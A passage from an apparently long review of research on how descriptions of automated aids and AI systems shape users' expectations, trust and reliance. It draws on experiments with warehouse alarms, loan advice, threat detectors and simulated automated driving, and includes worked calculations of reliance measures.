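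Some of the stubbornness was probably real, though. People whose estimates never changed ended a task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. They had started about as far off as the others and had seen results that were just as surprising, so they had as much to learn.

Biswas and colleagues also fitted a range of learning rules to 656 ten-trial sequences. "No change" fitted best in 36% of them, and a rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26%. This gives only limited support to unequal learning. When the researchers simulated sequences from the separate-rates rule, their method correctly identified it only 40% of the time. Having separate rates also does not mean that the rate for failures is higher. The prior strengths are uncertain as well, because only 440 of the 720 sets of answers yielded a usable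 value, and the researchers assumed a value of 10 for another 216.

People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. In the original analysis, when an estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, the starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Since the AI was the same, its record on one task is surely some evidence about how it will do on another, though Biswas and colleagues treat the carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Part of the link may also come from people who give high numbers to everything, although adjusting for participants' knowledge of AI barely changed it.

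The number of cases is harder to define for a system with many uses. Someone who has used a chatbot for 500 emails but never for a legal question has a lot of experience with the chatbot, but none using it for legal questions. If only a third of what she learned from the emails carries over, her expectations when she asks about a lease may still depend mostly on what she first heard about the chatbot.

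### Cases the user never sees

In the studies discussed so far, participants found out every time whether the aid was right. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get this feedback, and what they find out depends on what they do.

Suppose that an aid is 75% reliable, that people use it only while they think it is at least 70% reliable, and that the description they heard carries as much weight as ten cases they have seen. Someone who heard 60% never starts using the aid, so she still believes 60% a year later. Someone who heard the true figure of 75% has a one in four chance of giving up after the first case, because an error would lower her estimate to 7.5/11, or 68%. Someone who heard 90% would give up within three cases only if all three were errors, which has a chance of one in 64.

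Everyone who gives up on the aid underestimates it by then, even though they learned perfectly from every case they saw, and they learn nothing more about it afterwards. Exaggerated praise can therefore keep people using a good aid after an unlucky start, when an honest description would lead a quarter of them to give up at the first case.

Failing to check has the opposite effect. If a manager looks inside one truck in five and learns only from those, 120 loadings teach her as much as 24 would. With S = 10, the gap between the groups is then 8.8 points instead of 2.3. If she also assumes that the alarm was right whenever she didn't look, she arrives at:

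Perceived reliability = 1 − share of cases checked × error rate

If an alarm is 75% reliable and she checks it one time in five, it will seem 95% reliable to her, and more experience will only make her surer of that. A flattering description that persuades people to stop checking can therefore keep them from discovering that it is wrong. The laboratory tasks limited this effect, because the manager lost 200 points when a truck left half-empty, whether or not she had looked. False praise should last longer for products that run by themselves and that people have to choose to check, while a false bad reputation should last longer for products that people can leave switched off.

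Users who see every recommendation but never learn the right answer can still notice whether the system agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied such users in three randomised experiments. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This influence changed once they saw how well the model did overall. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports a similar pattern for advisers. Without feedback, the trust people reported depended on an adviser's agreement with them rather than its accuracy. Agreement still had some effect when people got feedback.

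It makes sense to concentrate on cases where one feels confident. If a person is right in 90% of those cases, and her errors are independent of the aid's, she will agree with a 60% reliable aid 58% of the time and with a 90% reliable aid 82% of the time. In cases where she is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 52% and 58%, a difference too small to notice.

Even so, people learn slowly about an aid's reliability from how often it agrees with them. If someone is right 70% of the time overall, a 60% reliable aid agrees with her in 54% of cases and a 90% reliable one in 66%. She needs roughly eight times as many cases to tell the two apart as she would if she saw the right answers. At that rate, 120 cases without feedback give her about as much information as 15 with it, and a description with a prior strength of 10 would still leave a gap of 12 points.

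Someone who used her rate of agreement with the aid as an estimate of its reliability would also get the wrong figure. If she is right 70% of the time and the aid 75%, and their errors are independent, they agree in 60% of cases when there are two possible answers. She would then underestimate the aid's reliability by 15 points, even without giving its failures extra weight. If she and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often, and the aid will look more reliable than it would if their errors were independent.

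### When the description and the outcomes disagree

Experience can change people's decisions even when a description is complete and true. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008), in *Feedback Produces Divergence from Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, had people choose repeatedly between gambles with the exact odds shown. Only some saw the result of each choice. The results added no information about the odds, but people who saw them gave less weight to small probabilities than people who didn't. Even a correct and complete figure seems to carry only limited weight against experience.

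This is worrying for very reliable systems, because people who use one only briefly usually see no failures. If a system fails in 2% of cases, about two-thirds of the people who use it 20 times will not see it fail, and they may gradually stop acting on an accurate warning about those failures.

The counting rule also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the prior strength stays fixed. If it did, raising the stated figure by 10 points would raise everyone's estimate by the same amount after a given number of cases, whatever they had observed. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, however, the effect of a model's stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people observed. People may give a description less weight once their experience contradicts it. The effect of a badly exaggerated claim could then fade faster than that of a slightly exaggerated one. But the experiments measured people's trust in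 the model and whether they switched to its answer, rather than their estimates of its reliability, so the pattern could also come from how people turn a belief into a rating or a choice.

But a description could also alter what people learn from perfectly clear outcomes. In *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose between symbols that were rewarded with different probabilities. They wrongly told participants that one symbol had the best or the worst chance of being rewarded. People kept choosing in line with the instruction even though their own results contradicted it.

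Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. Either people learned the true odds but the instruction overrode this knowledge when they chose, or the instruction distorted their learning by giving more weight to results that agreed with it and less to those that didn't. The model that best fitted people's choices was based on the second explanation.

With the 75% reliable aid, this distortion produces a permanent gap, which ordinary unequal learning cannot do. Suppose that people learn at a rate of 0.05 from outcomes that agree with the description and 0.025 from outcomes that contradict it. Those who heard praise settle at an average of 86%, and those who heard criticism settle at 60%. More cases won't close the gap, because each group keeps learning more from outcomes that agree with the description it heard.

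Nobody seems to have tested this with a description of an automated aid, and the findings may not apply to alarms. A manager has some idea of how an alarm works and why it might fail, whereas participants in the symbol task had only the instruction and their results. The two explanations also have different implications for a manager who learns after a month that the brochure was wrong. If the brochure only overrode what she knew, she could disregard it and rely on an accurate memory of the alarm's record. If it distorted her learning, her memory of that month would still be biased after the correction.

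## Whether expectations help people rely on the right advice

A description that raises someone's opinion of a system might not change how she uses it. If it does, she will probably follow the system's advice more often, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. An experimenter has to look at both cases to find out whether the description helped her.

### Counting good and bad advice separately

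*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure whether people rely on the right advice. Each person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The measure leaves out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because it is unclear whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If there are two possible answers, four outcomes remain.

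| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two shares summarise them:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

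Someone who always recognised good and bad advice would score 100% on both. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 60% on the first and 40% on the second. The two shares add up to 100% whenever people switch at random, so a sum above 100% suggests that they can somewhat tell good advice from bad.

Many experimenters report simpler measures that don't account for who was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found each in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Suppose two people each disagree with an aid in 40 of 100 cases, and the aid is right in 30 of those 40. Both people switch 24 times, so both end up agreeing with it in 84 cases. One switches only when the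 aid is right, and gets 34 of the 40 disputed cases right. The other follows all 10 wrong recommendations and 14 right ones, and gets only 14 right.

The measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose require people to answer before seeing the advice, so they have to do the work that the aid is supposed to save. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. The method doesn't suit an alarm, since a warehouse manager makes no guess about a truck before the notice appears. Experimenters can still count how often people follow right and wrong signals, but they won't know what people would have done without the alarm.

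### When it pays to accept more advice

Take an aid that is right in 75 of 100 cases. After hearing a low description of it, users accept 60% of its advice, and after a high one they accept 80%. They can't tell good advice from bad, so they accept the same share of each and decide the other cases alone. Their accuracy is then:

Accuracy = acceptance × 75% + (1 − acceptance) × accuracy alone

| Accuracy alone | Description | Correct when the aid is right (of 75) | Correct when the aid is wrong (of 25) | Total |
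|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Low | 60 | 5 | 65% |
| 50% | High | 67.5 | 2.5 | 70% |
| 85% | Low | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79% |
| 85% | High | 72.75 | 4.25 | 77% |

The example assumes that the user is as likely to be right about a case the aid gets wrong as about any other. If she and the aid tended to make mistakes on the same cases, she would correct fewer of the aid's errors. But the totals would stay the same as long as she accepted advice without regard to whether she or the aid was right.

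The change in accuracy is the change in acceptance multiplied by the difference in skill between the aid and the user. The weaker user gains 5 points (20% of 25), and the stronger one loses 2 (20% of −10). A description that raises acceptance of right and wrong advice equally therefore helps only users weaker than the aid. Users better than the aid would do best with the unflattering description, even if it is false.

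Neither description produces the best result for either user. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect an aid's errors, people should always follow it when it is better than they are, and never when it is worse. The weaker user would then score 75% and the stronger one 85%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following an aid too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it. The weaker user who accepts 60% of the advice loses ten points by following the aid too little, and better expectations could recover them. But she can't get above 75% unless she learns to recognise some of the aid's errors.

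Even a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong improves accuracy. If the stronger user accepted 85% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, she would still accept 80% of the advice overall, but her accuracy would be about 81% instead of 77%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues prove in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that if people can't tell good advice from bad, and the aid is better than chance, following it more always raises expected accuracy. This seems to contradict the example only because the two treat rejection differently. In their model, someone who rejects one of two answers gives the other, whereas a user in the example who sets the advice aside may still reach the same answer on her own. Schoeffer and colleagues would count a skilled user who ignored the aid completely as telling good advice from bad,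 because she would match it in 85% of the cases it got right and 15% of those it got wrong.

They also show that accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether people relied on the right advice. If an aid is right 70% of the time and people using it are also right 70% of the time, they may have followed anything from 40% to 100% of its advice. So when a description raises accuracy, experimenters still have to check whether people got better at choosing which advice to follow or just followed more of it.

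### High expectations in a baseball game

Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, tested whether expectations affect the acceptance of good and bad advice. Sixty-two people who had passed a quiz on baseball predicted the results of 12 games with help from a computer program. Everyone saw the same recommendations, eight good and four poor. Following all of them would have earned an average of 15 points a game.

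One group heard that the program averaged 18 points and its data were complete, with no known errors. The other heard that it averaged 12 points and its data had errors and gaps. Solomon also showed the first group settings that earlier participants had considered useful for predicting games, and the second group settings they had considered poor. Before seeing each recommendation, the first group expected the program to score 16.5 points on average, and the second group expected 10.8.

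Higher expectations made people follow the recommendations more. Solomon estimated this effect using only the differences in expectations that random assignment had produced, so that people's general tendency to trust would not distort it. The estimate implies that the gap in expectations between the two groups made the high group about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the program's winner. People also noticed quality, and were about 23 points less likely to choose the program's winner when the recommendation was poor.

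Solomon concluded that high expectations made people more likely to accept both good and poor advice. However, the statistical model estimated a single effect of expectations for both kinds of advice, so it supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to. It shows that people with high expectations followed more advice overall, but it could not have detected a difference in the effect between good and poor advice.

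People with higher expectations also scored slightly more. A difference in expectations as large as the one between the groups went with about 0.8 more points a game, while a poor recommendation lowered scores by about 6 points. Solomon attributes the gain to the program making twice as many good recommendations as poor ones, and suggests that high expectations could have hurt people if the program had been much less reliable. The worked example shows the same pattern. But the estimate for points compared people by the expectations they reported, whatever had caused them, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the estimate for agreement.

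Neither expectations nor agreement showed any trend over the 12 games. This is weak evidence about how long a description's effect lasts, because participants learned their scores only at the end and so had almost no feedback to correct their expectations.

### A figure of 75%, and some comparisons

Solomon used false claims to raise or lower expectations. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested an honest figure. In the study, 281 people accepted or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was right in seven of the ten cases. One group saw only the advice, a second was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third saw the same figure with a comparison. Some people in the third group read that the system was "about as accurate as the five day weather forecast", while others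 read that it was as reliable as French trains are punctual, or as a Covid vaccine is protective.

Telling people the system's accuracy had no significant effect on their trust or on any measure of reliance. They were right in 54% of cases when they weren't told the accuracy and 55% when they were. They would have been right in 70% if they had accepted every recommendation, so they followed the system too little.

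They also seem to have been unable to tell when it was right. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got 43% of the decisions right. Participants in the main study switched to the system's answer in about 42% of disagreements. If someone with the pilot group's accuracy switched that often at random, she would score:

43% + 42% × (70% − 43%) ≈ 54%

This is what people who saw only the advice scored. Across all participants, relative AI reliance averaged about 39% and relative self-reliance about 41%. Random switching would make the two add up to 100%, so taken literally, these averages mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. But the system made only three errors, so each person's self-reliance score depends on at most three decisions, and anyone whose first answer was wrong in all three cases had no chance to show correct self-reliance.

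Accuracy was 48% in the group that saw the comparisons, significantly lower than in the other two groups. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons made people more aware that the system could fail, so following it seemed riskier than trusting themselves. Some comments fit this explanation, including one from a participant who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and found the comparison ironic. However, agreement and switching did not fall significantly, so the cause of the lower accuracy remains unclear. A second study, in which 248 people each saw all three comparisons, found no significant differences between them. It had no group without a comparison, so it could not confirm that comparisons do harm.

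Stated accuracy figures can still affect use. He and colleagues compared only a moderate figure, 75%, with no figure, and 75% may have been close to what people already assumed. They note that in experiments by Yin and colleagues, people who saw no stated accuracy agreed with the model in about 75% of final decisions. Stating 60% or 70% did not change this, and stating 90% or 95% raised it only to about 80%. The effect disappeared after people saw the model's actual performance halfway through.

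The loan study does offer some evidence that a general willingness to trust has the same two-sided effect that Solomon proposed. People who tended to trust automated systems had higher relative AI reliance (a correlation of 0.27) and lower relative self-reliance (−0.18). They were also more accurate (0.20), as one would expect when the system performs better than its users.

### Explanations and practice

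More recent experiments have mostly tried to improve reliance by explaining individual recommendations or giving people practice, rather than by describing the system as good or bad. Several are still informative because they measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to follow more good advice, raising relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 33% compared with explanations that listed the features behind a recommendation. They also led people to follow more bad advice, lowering relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation.

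*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 points for another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations made people follow the advice more, and this increase did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the improvement as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

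Interventions can also lower acceptance too much. In *To Err Is AI!*, a study with 234 participants, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) used a debugging exercise that they hoped would teach people when to rely on an AI system. The exercise reduced reliance instead of making it more appropriate. The researchers suspect that people saw the system's weaknesses too early. If so, teaching people about particular faults had much the same effect as a general warning.

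*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing users supporting explanations only when their trust is low, on the hypothesis that this will reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance by as much. The same reasoning applies to descriptions, since praise is more likely to help someone who follows an aid too little than someone who already accepts all its advice. A brochure can't be tailored in this way because every buyer reads the same one.

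Two experiments from 2026 varied the description itself. Morabito and colleagues used web pages about a language model, and the other experiment used an "AI" computer mouse. Neither found a difference in performance, but scores can stay similar when over-reliance and under-reliance change in opposite directions.

### Information about when an aid is right

A description can specify which outputs deserve more trust, rather than raising or lowering acceptance of them all. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) gave 60 students accurate figures about an automated threat detector and varied only the kind of figure. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of the screen while the detector searched drone photographs for people and gave a "Danger" alert when it found someone. Students could check the photographs themselves, but the tracking display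 disappeared while they looked.

Each participant completed 50 trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time. The table shows the results for the less reliable detector.

| Type of figure | What people heard | Acted on alerts without checking | Left silence unchecked | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% of all its responses are right | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
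| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Detection rates | It detects 87% of threats, and stays silent in 69% of safe scenes | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |

The most useful fact about this detector is that it is far more likely to be right when it gives no alert than when it gives one. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, but the predictive values show it directly. People can work it out from the detection rates only if they also know how common threats are and can do the calculation.

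Du and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then 10,000 bags include 100 threats, of which the scanner detects 95. It also raises a false alarm for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real, although both advertised figures were 95%.

Students who heard the predictive values accepted the system's silence without checking significantly more often than either of the other groups. They also acted on the fewest alerts without checking, but the groups' responses to alerts did not differ significantly. General praise of the system is unlikely to produce this pattern, because it gives people no reason to trust silence more and alerts less.

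Students who heard the detection rates scored significantly lower over the two sessions than the other two groups, who did not differ significantly from each other. The difference came from the tracking task, where unnecessary checks lowered the score. Accuracy in finding threats was similar in all three groups. Trust did not differ significantly between them either, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in scores.

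Du and colleagues argue that people's behaviour should match the predictive values, so if silence is right 92% of the time, people should leave it unchecked about 92% of the time. But checking the other 8% at random would catch few of the missed threats, as with the manager who checked one loading in ten. A check is worthwhile if its expected benefit outweighs what people give up to make it. A correct detection decision earned up to 5 points, so checking a silence could gain at most 0.4 points on average (8% of 5), while checking an alert could gain up to 2.3 (46% of 5). Students who checked most alerts may therefore have acted more sensibly than Du and colleagues allow. The students' scores are better evidence in favour of predictive values than how closely their checking matched those values.

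The experiment also had no control group that was told nothing, so it can't show how much any of these figures helped. Each group had only about 20 people, and they practised calculating the figures until they got an example right, which is more preparation than most users receive.

### Why beliefs can change when use does not

Descriptions often change beliefs more than they change behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, for example, found a lasting difference in perceived reliability but few differences in how people used the system. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs did predict whether people delegated a decision to the AI. But a change in belief affects a decision only if it is large enough to change which option seems better.

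How much expectations matter depends partly on how many points people lose by checking. In the warehouse task, a wrong dispatch left people 300 points worse off than a correct one. Someone who thinks the alarm is 90% reliable expects to lose 30 points by not checking (10% of 300), and someone who thinks it is 60% reliable expects to lose 120. Looking inside the truck means making fewer package matches, which are worth 10 points each. Their different beliefs should lead to different behaviour only if a look loses them between three and twelve matches. Both should look every time if they would lose fewer, and neither should look if they would lose more.

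In practice, people are less exact than this, but they do seem to weigh effort against the stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in an email to their boss, than when they only have to judge the tone of a tweet.

People's other tasks can influence their reliance more than the description does. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the influences on reliance and notes that researchers have linked harder tasks to more over-reliance. Too low a workload can also affect reliance. Some students in Du and colleagues' experiment said that the tracking task was boring and that they preferred to check the photographs, even if this wasn't the best strategy. Telling them how reliable the detector was would not have removed this reason for checking.

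People also compare an aid with themselves, as Hutchinson and colleagues found, so those who are confident in their own judgement may ignore the aid whatever they have heard about it. In the loan study, where people's unaided accuracy was so poor, He and colleagues suspect that this is why the figure of 75% had no effect. They did not measure how good people thought they were at judging loans, so this remains a guess. Yin and colleagues' participants relied more on the model after seeing both its performance and their own, which gives the guess some support. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the same possibility as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate their ability. If overconfidence is the obstacle, telling people more about the aid will do little, and they need feedback on their own performance.

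People's use of an aid can also change when their beliefs about it do not. In another of Solomon's baseball experiments, people who had chosen the program's settings followed both its good and its poor recommendations more than people who received the same recommendations from settings chosen by others, but the two groups rated the settings as equally effective. People may follow an aid partly because they feel ownership of it, which a question about its reliability would not measure.

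Finally, a real difference in use may be harder to measure. In the loan study, each person initially disagreed with the system in only about five of ten cases. Each switch therefore changed their switch fraction by about 20 percentage points, and chance alone would typically move it by 22 points in either direction. The agreement fraction is even less sensitive, because it includes the cases in which the person had already chosen the system's answer. When those make up half of all cases, 20 points more switching produces only 10 points more agreement.

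Even a good measure of use reflects many things besides belief. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance thus accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Suppose that a belief about reliability is linked to use to the same degree, and that a description affects use only by changing this belief. If the description moves beliefs by 0.8 standard deviations, it should move use by about 0.34. The number of people per group for an 80% chance of detecting each effect is then:

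Beliefs: 2 × 2.8² / 0.8² ≈ 25

Use: 2 × 2.8² / 0.34² ≈ 136

An experiment with 25 people per group would usually detect the change in belief, but would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the resulting change in use.

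## Introductions, first failures and weeks of driving

Even if the effect of a description fades, people may be harmed before it does. A driver who trusts an automated car too much may meet a situation it can't handle in the first twenty minutes, while a warehouse manager who trusts the alarm too much for that long loses some points and can earn them back. Driving is a good test of this because one failure can kill, and because some researchers have followed drivers for weeks or months.

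The cars in these studies leave different amounts of work to the driver. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car in front. Partial automation also steers, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. With conditional automation, the driver may look away until the car issues a take-over request, a signal that the driver must take control.

### Six collisions against none

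Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) had 40 people take a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated car with conditional automation. Half first received an introduction designed to raise their trust, and half received one designed to lower it. According to *Driver Research*, an article from the simulator company FAAC, both groups watched a video on how automated cars work, read a text and took a short practice drive. The trust-lowering video had an extra scene in which someone took over from the car in an undramatic situation. The trust-lowering text described take-overs as possible at any time, while the trust-raising text described them as unlikely but possible.

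During the main drive, participants also had a task that took their eyes off the road. Those given the trust-raising introduction looked at the task more, and at the road and instruments less, than the other group. Partway through, all the drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle. The trust-raising group took over about 1.15 seconds later on average, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel 38 metres. Six of the 20 drivers in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the introductions had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

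But the practice drives also differed. The trust-raising group practised taking over on an empty road, while the trust-lowering group had to take over at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle, a situation very similar to the emergency they were about to face. The collisions are good evidence that a few minutes of preparation can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much of the difference between the groups came from what people had read and heard.

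In two other situations, taking over was optional. According to the paper's abstract, the trust-raising group had 3.65 times the odds of overruling the car before the emergency and 5 times the odds after it. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* reports the opposite direction, with the trust-lowering group taking control 2.5 times as often. The sizes are compatible, because if 62.5% of one group and 25% of the other take over, the first group does so 2.5 times as often and has five times the odds. But the directions conflict, and the abstract probably states the comparison the wrong way round, since it would be strange for the people who watched the road less to intervene more.

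In either case, the groups still used the car differently after the emergency. One alarming event didn't remove the effect of the introduction, at least in the few minutes that remained.

A rough calculation shows how much harm a fading effect could do. Suppose that an emergency occurs once in 1,000 drives, that a flattering introduction raises the chance of crashing in it by 30 percentage points, as in this experiment, and that this effect halves with every drive. The extra risk per driver is then:

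0.001 × 0.30 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.0006

That is 600 extra collisions for every million new drivers. If the effect never faded, the same million drivers would have about 150,000 extra collisions over 500 drives each. Fading would prevent nearly all of the harm, but the remaining 600 collisions still matter. The calculation also assumes that each drive makes people more cautious, when an uneventful drive could easily make them less cautious.

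### Three accounts of the same cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using adaptive cruise control. A third of them read a correct description of the system and its faults, a third read an idealised description that left the faults out, and a third read a description that added faults the system didn't have. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the results.

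| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to situations the system might not handle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on a second task beforehand |
| Idealised, faults left out | Began somewhat higher, then fell without recovering | Drivers cut back only after meeting the fault once |
| Extra faults added | Began lower, then rose steadily | Drivers soon stopped expecting the faults that never occurred |

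The second task was a visual search that drivers could do at their own pace. Beggiato used that pace to measure awareness, reasoning that people who expect trouble will look at the road instead of the search task.

All three groups' understanding of the system converged towards that of the correctly informed group, as one would expect if experience replaces a description. Their trust did not converge in the same way. The drivers given the idealised description learned what the system could do and liked it less each time, while the correctly informed drivers met the same faults and trusted it more each time. The loss of trust therefore probably came from surprise at the faults, since the faults themselves can't explain it.

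The third group's trust rose even though its members had heard unfair criticism, which counts against the view that low expectations last. The thesis concludes that such criticism does no harm in the long run. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, by contrast, found that an understated reliability figure still affected people's estimates after four days. One possible reason is that a specific fault is easier to disprove than a percentage. Someone who has heard that cruise control fails in tunnels can check by driving through one, but no single drive can show that a system is 75% reliable rather than 60%.

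With 17 people per group, a comparison at any one time would reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation or more (2.8 × √(2/17) ≈ 0.96). Moderate lasting harm from the unfair criticism could easily have gone unnoticed.

By the second drive, people were already paying less attention to the situations in which false warnings had led them to expect a fault. This is reassuring because the faults didn't exist, but it is also worrying, since a driver who hasn't met a fault can't tell whether the warning was false or the fault is rare. People will therefore also forget a true warning about something that happens once a year.

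### Hearing about a malfunction in advance

If surprise causes the loss of trust, telling people about a malfunction beforehand should prevent that loss. Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University tested this in two simulator experiments with conditional automation. In the first, 31 people rated their trust after each of seven automated overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway and pulled over to a safe stop. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. By the end, their trust didn't differ significantly from that of people who had seen no malfunction.

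The second experiment added an explanation. Some of its 47 participants heard that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

| Trust among people who met the malfunction | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information beforehand | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
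| Detailed information beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The fall was significant in the first group but not in the second. However, the groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the analysis did not compare the two falls directly. The informed group had also experienced a malfunction and a safe stop in practice, and may have stayed calm because of that experience rather than because of what they had heard. Körber and colleagues' design has the same weakness.

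The detailed information didn't noticeably lower people's trust in the car. Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.2 among people who had received it and 5.3 among the rest. Trust in the informed group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher than in the other group, so a modest reduction in initial trust remains possible.

Steady trust also doesn't guarantee safety. A driver whose trust dips after a malfunction may watch the road more closely for a while, which could help if another malfunction follows. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that trust fell immediately after an automation failure and later recovered fully, while drivers' monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. If this is typical, a failure doesn't leave people more watchful for long, whether or not they expected it.

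### What weeks and months of driving teach

Several longer studies followed drivers without giving different groups different descriptions. They show what people learn when nobody corrects them, but they can't show how long a description's effect lasts.

In a second study in Beggiato's thesis, 15 drivers read the owner's manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Trust followed the power law of learning, a common pattern in which each session adds less than the one before. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. Trust never dropped, which fits the idea that limitations do little to reduce trust when drivers already know about them. But the drivers again forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered, even though the warnings were true this time.

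The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 drivers for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding of the system improved, mostly because they learned about its limits. But after six months of learning mainly by owning the car, they still understood the system less well than a group from an earlier study that had received thorough training. Drivers who knew little did not improve, and some knew less at the end than at the start. One subgroup knew little but was highly confident. Drivers like these have stopped learning without realizing it, so experience can hardly be relied on to correct a flattering description of the system.

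Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a late failure in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Over 9 to 13 days, 45 people made five commutes through a simulated city in a partially automated car. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until the last drive. The other 23 encountered five limits per drive, such as a left turn the car couldn't make, each announced by a take-over request four seconds ahead. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed silently for everyone. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barrier, while the display still showed the automation as active. Drivers had almost six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

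| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits on every drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Before every drive, an experimenter reminded each person that they were responsible for monitoring the car and the road. The car also sounded a warning if they looked away for more than five seconds. Most still reacted late, so a general reminder to pay attention apparently has little effect by the fifth uneventful commute.

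Drivers who had encountered the car's limits reacted significantly faster. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering limits keeps trust in line with what the car can do. But the two groups came from separate studies run several months apart, and the group that encountered limits already trusted the car less before its first drive, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Whatever made these drivers more sceptical might also have made them react faster. There were too few collisions to help settle the question.

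Trust before each drive rose over the five sessions, and drivers without limits seemed to take longer glances away from the road as the days went by, though the researchers did not test that trend. They also cite four-week trials on real roads in which distraction and hands-off driving became more likely each week. The influence of an exaggerated description fades when people meet the failures it left out. But if the car seldom fails, experience confirms the description, and drivers may be least prepared when the first failure comes.

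### Wording, brands and names

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), Li, Ye and colleagues found that trust in an automated car did not differ significantly whether its description mentioned failure or success. They showed 30 people in a driving simulator both "a relatively low chance of failure" and "a relatively high chance of success". The phrases mean the same thing, but the first might make people think about crashing. At the end of each of 16 short trips, the car suggested braking or going straight at a foggy junction, and its suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Trust averaged 3.56 out of 5 with the failure wording and 3.47 with the success wording, so any effect is small and in the opposite direction to the one expected.

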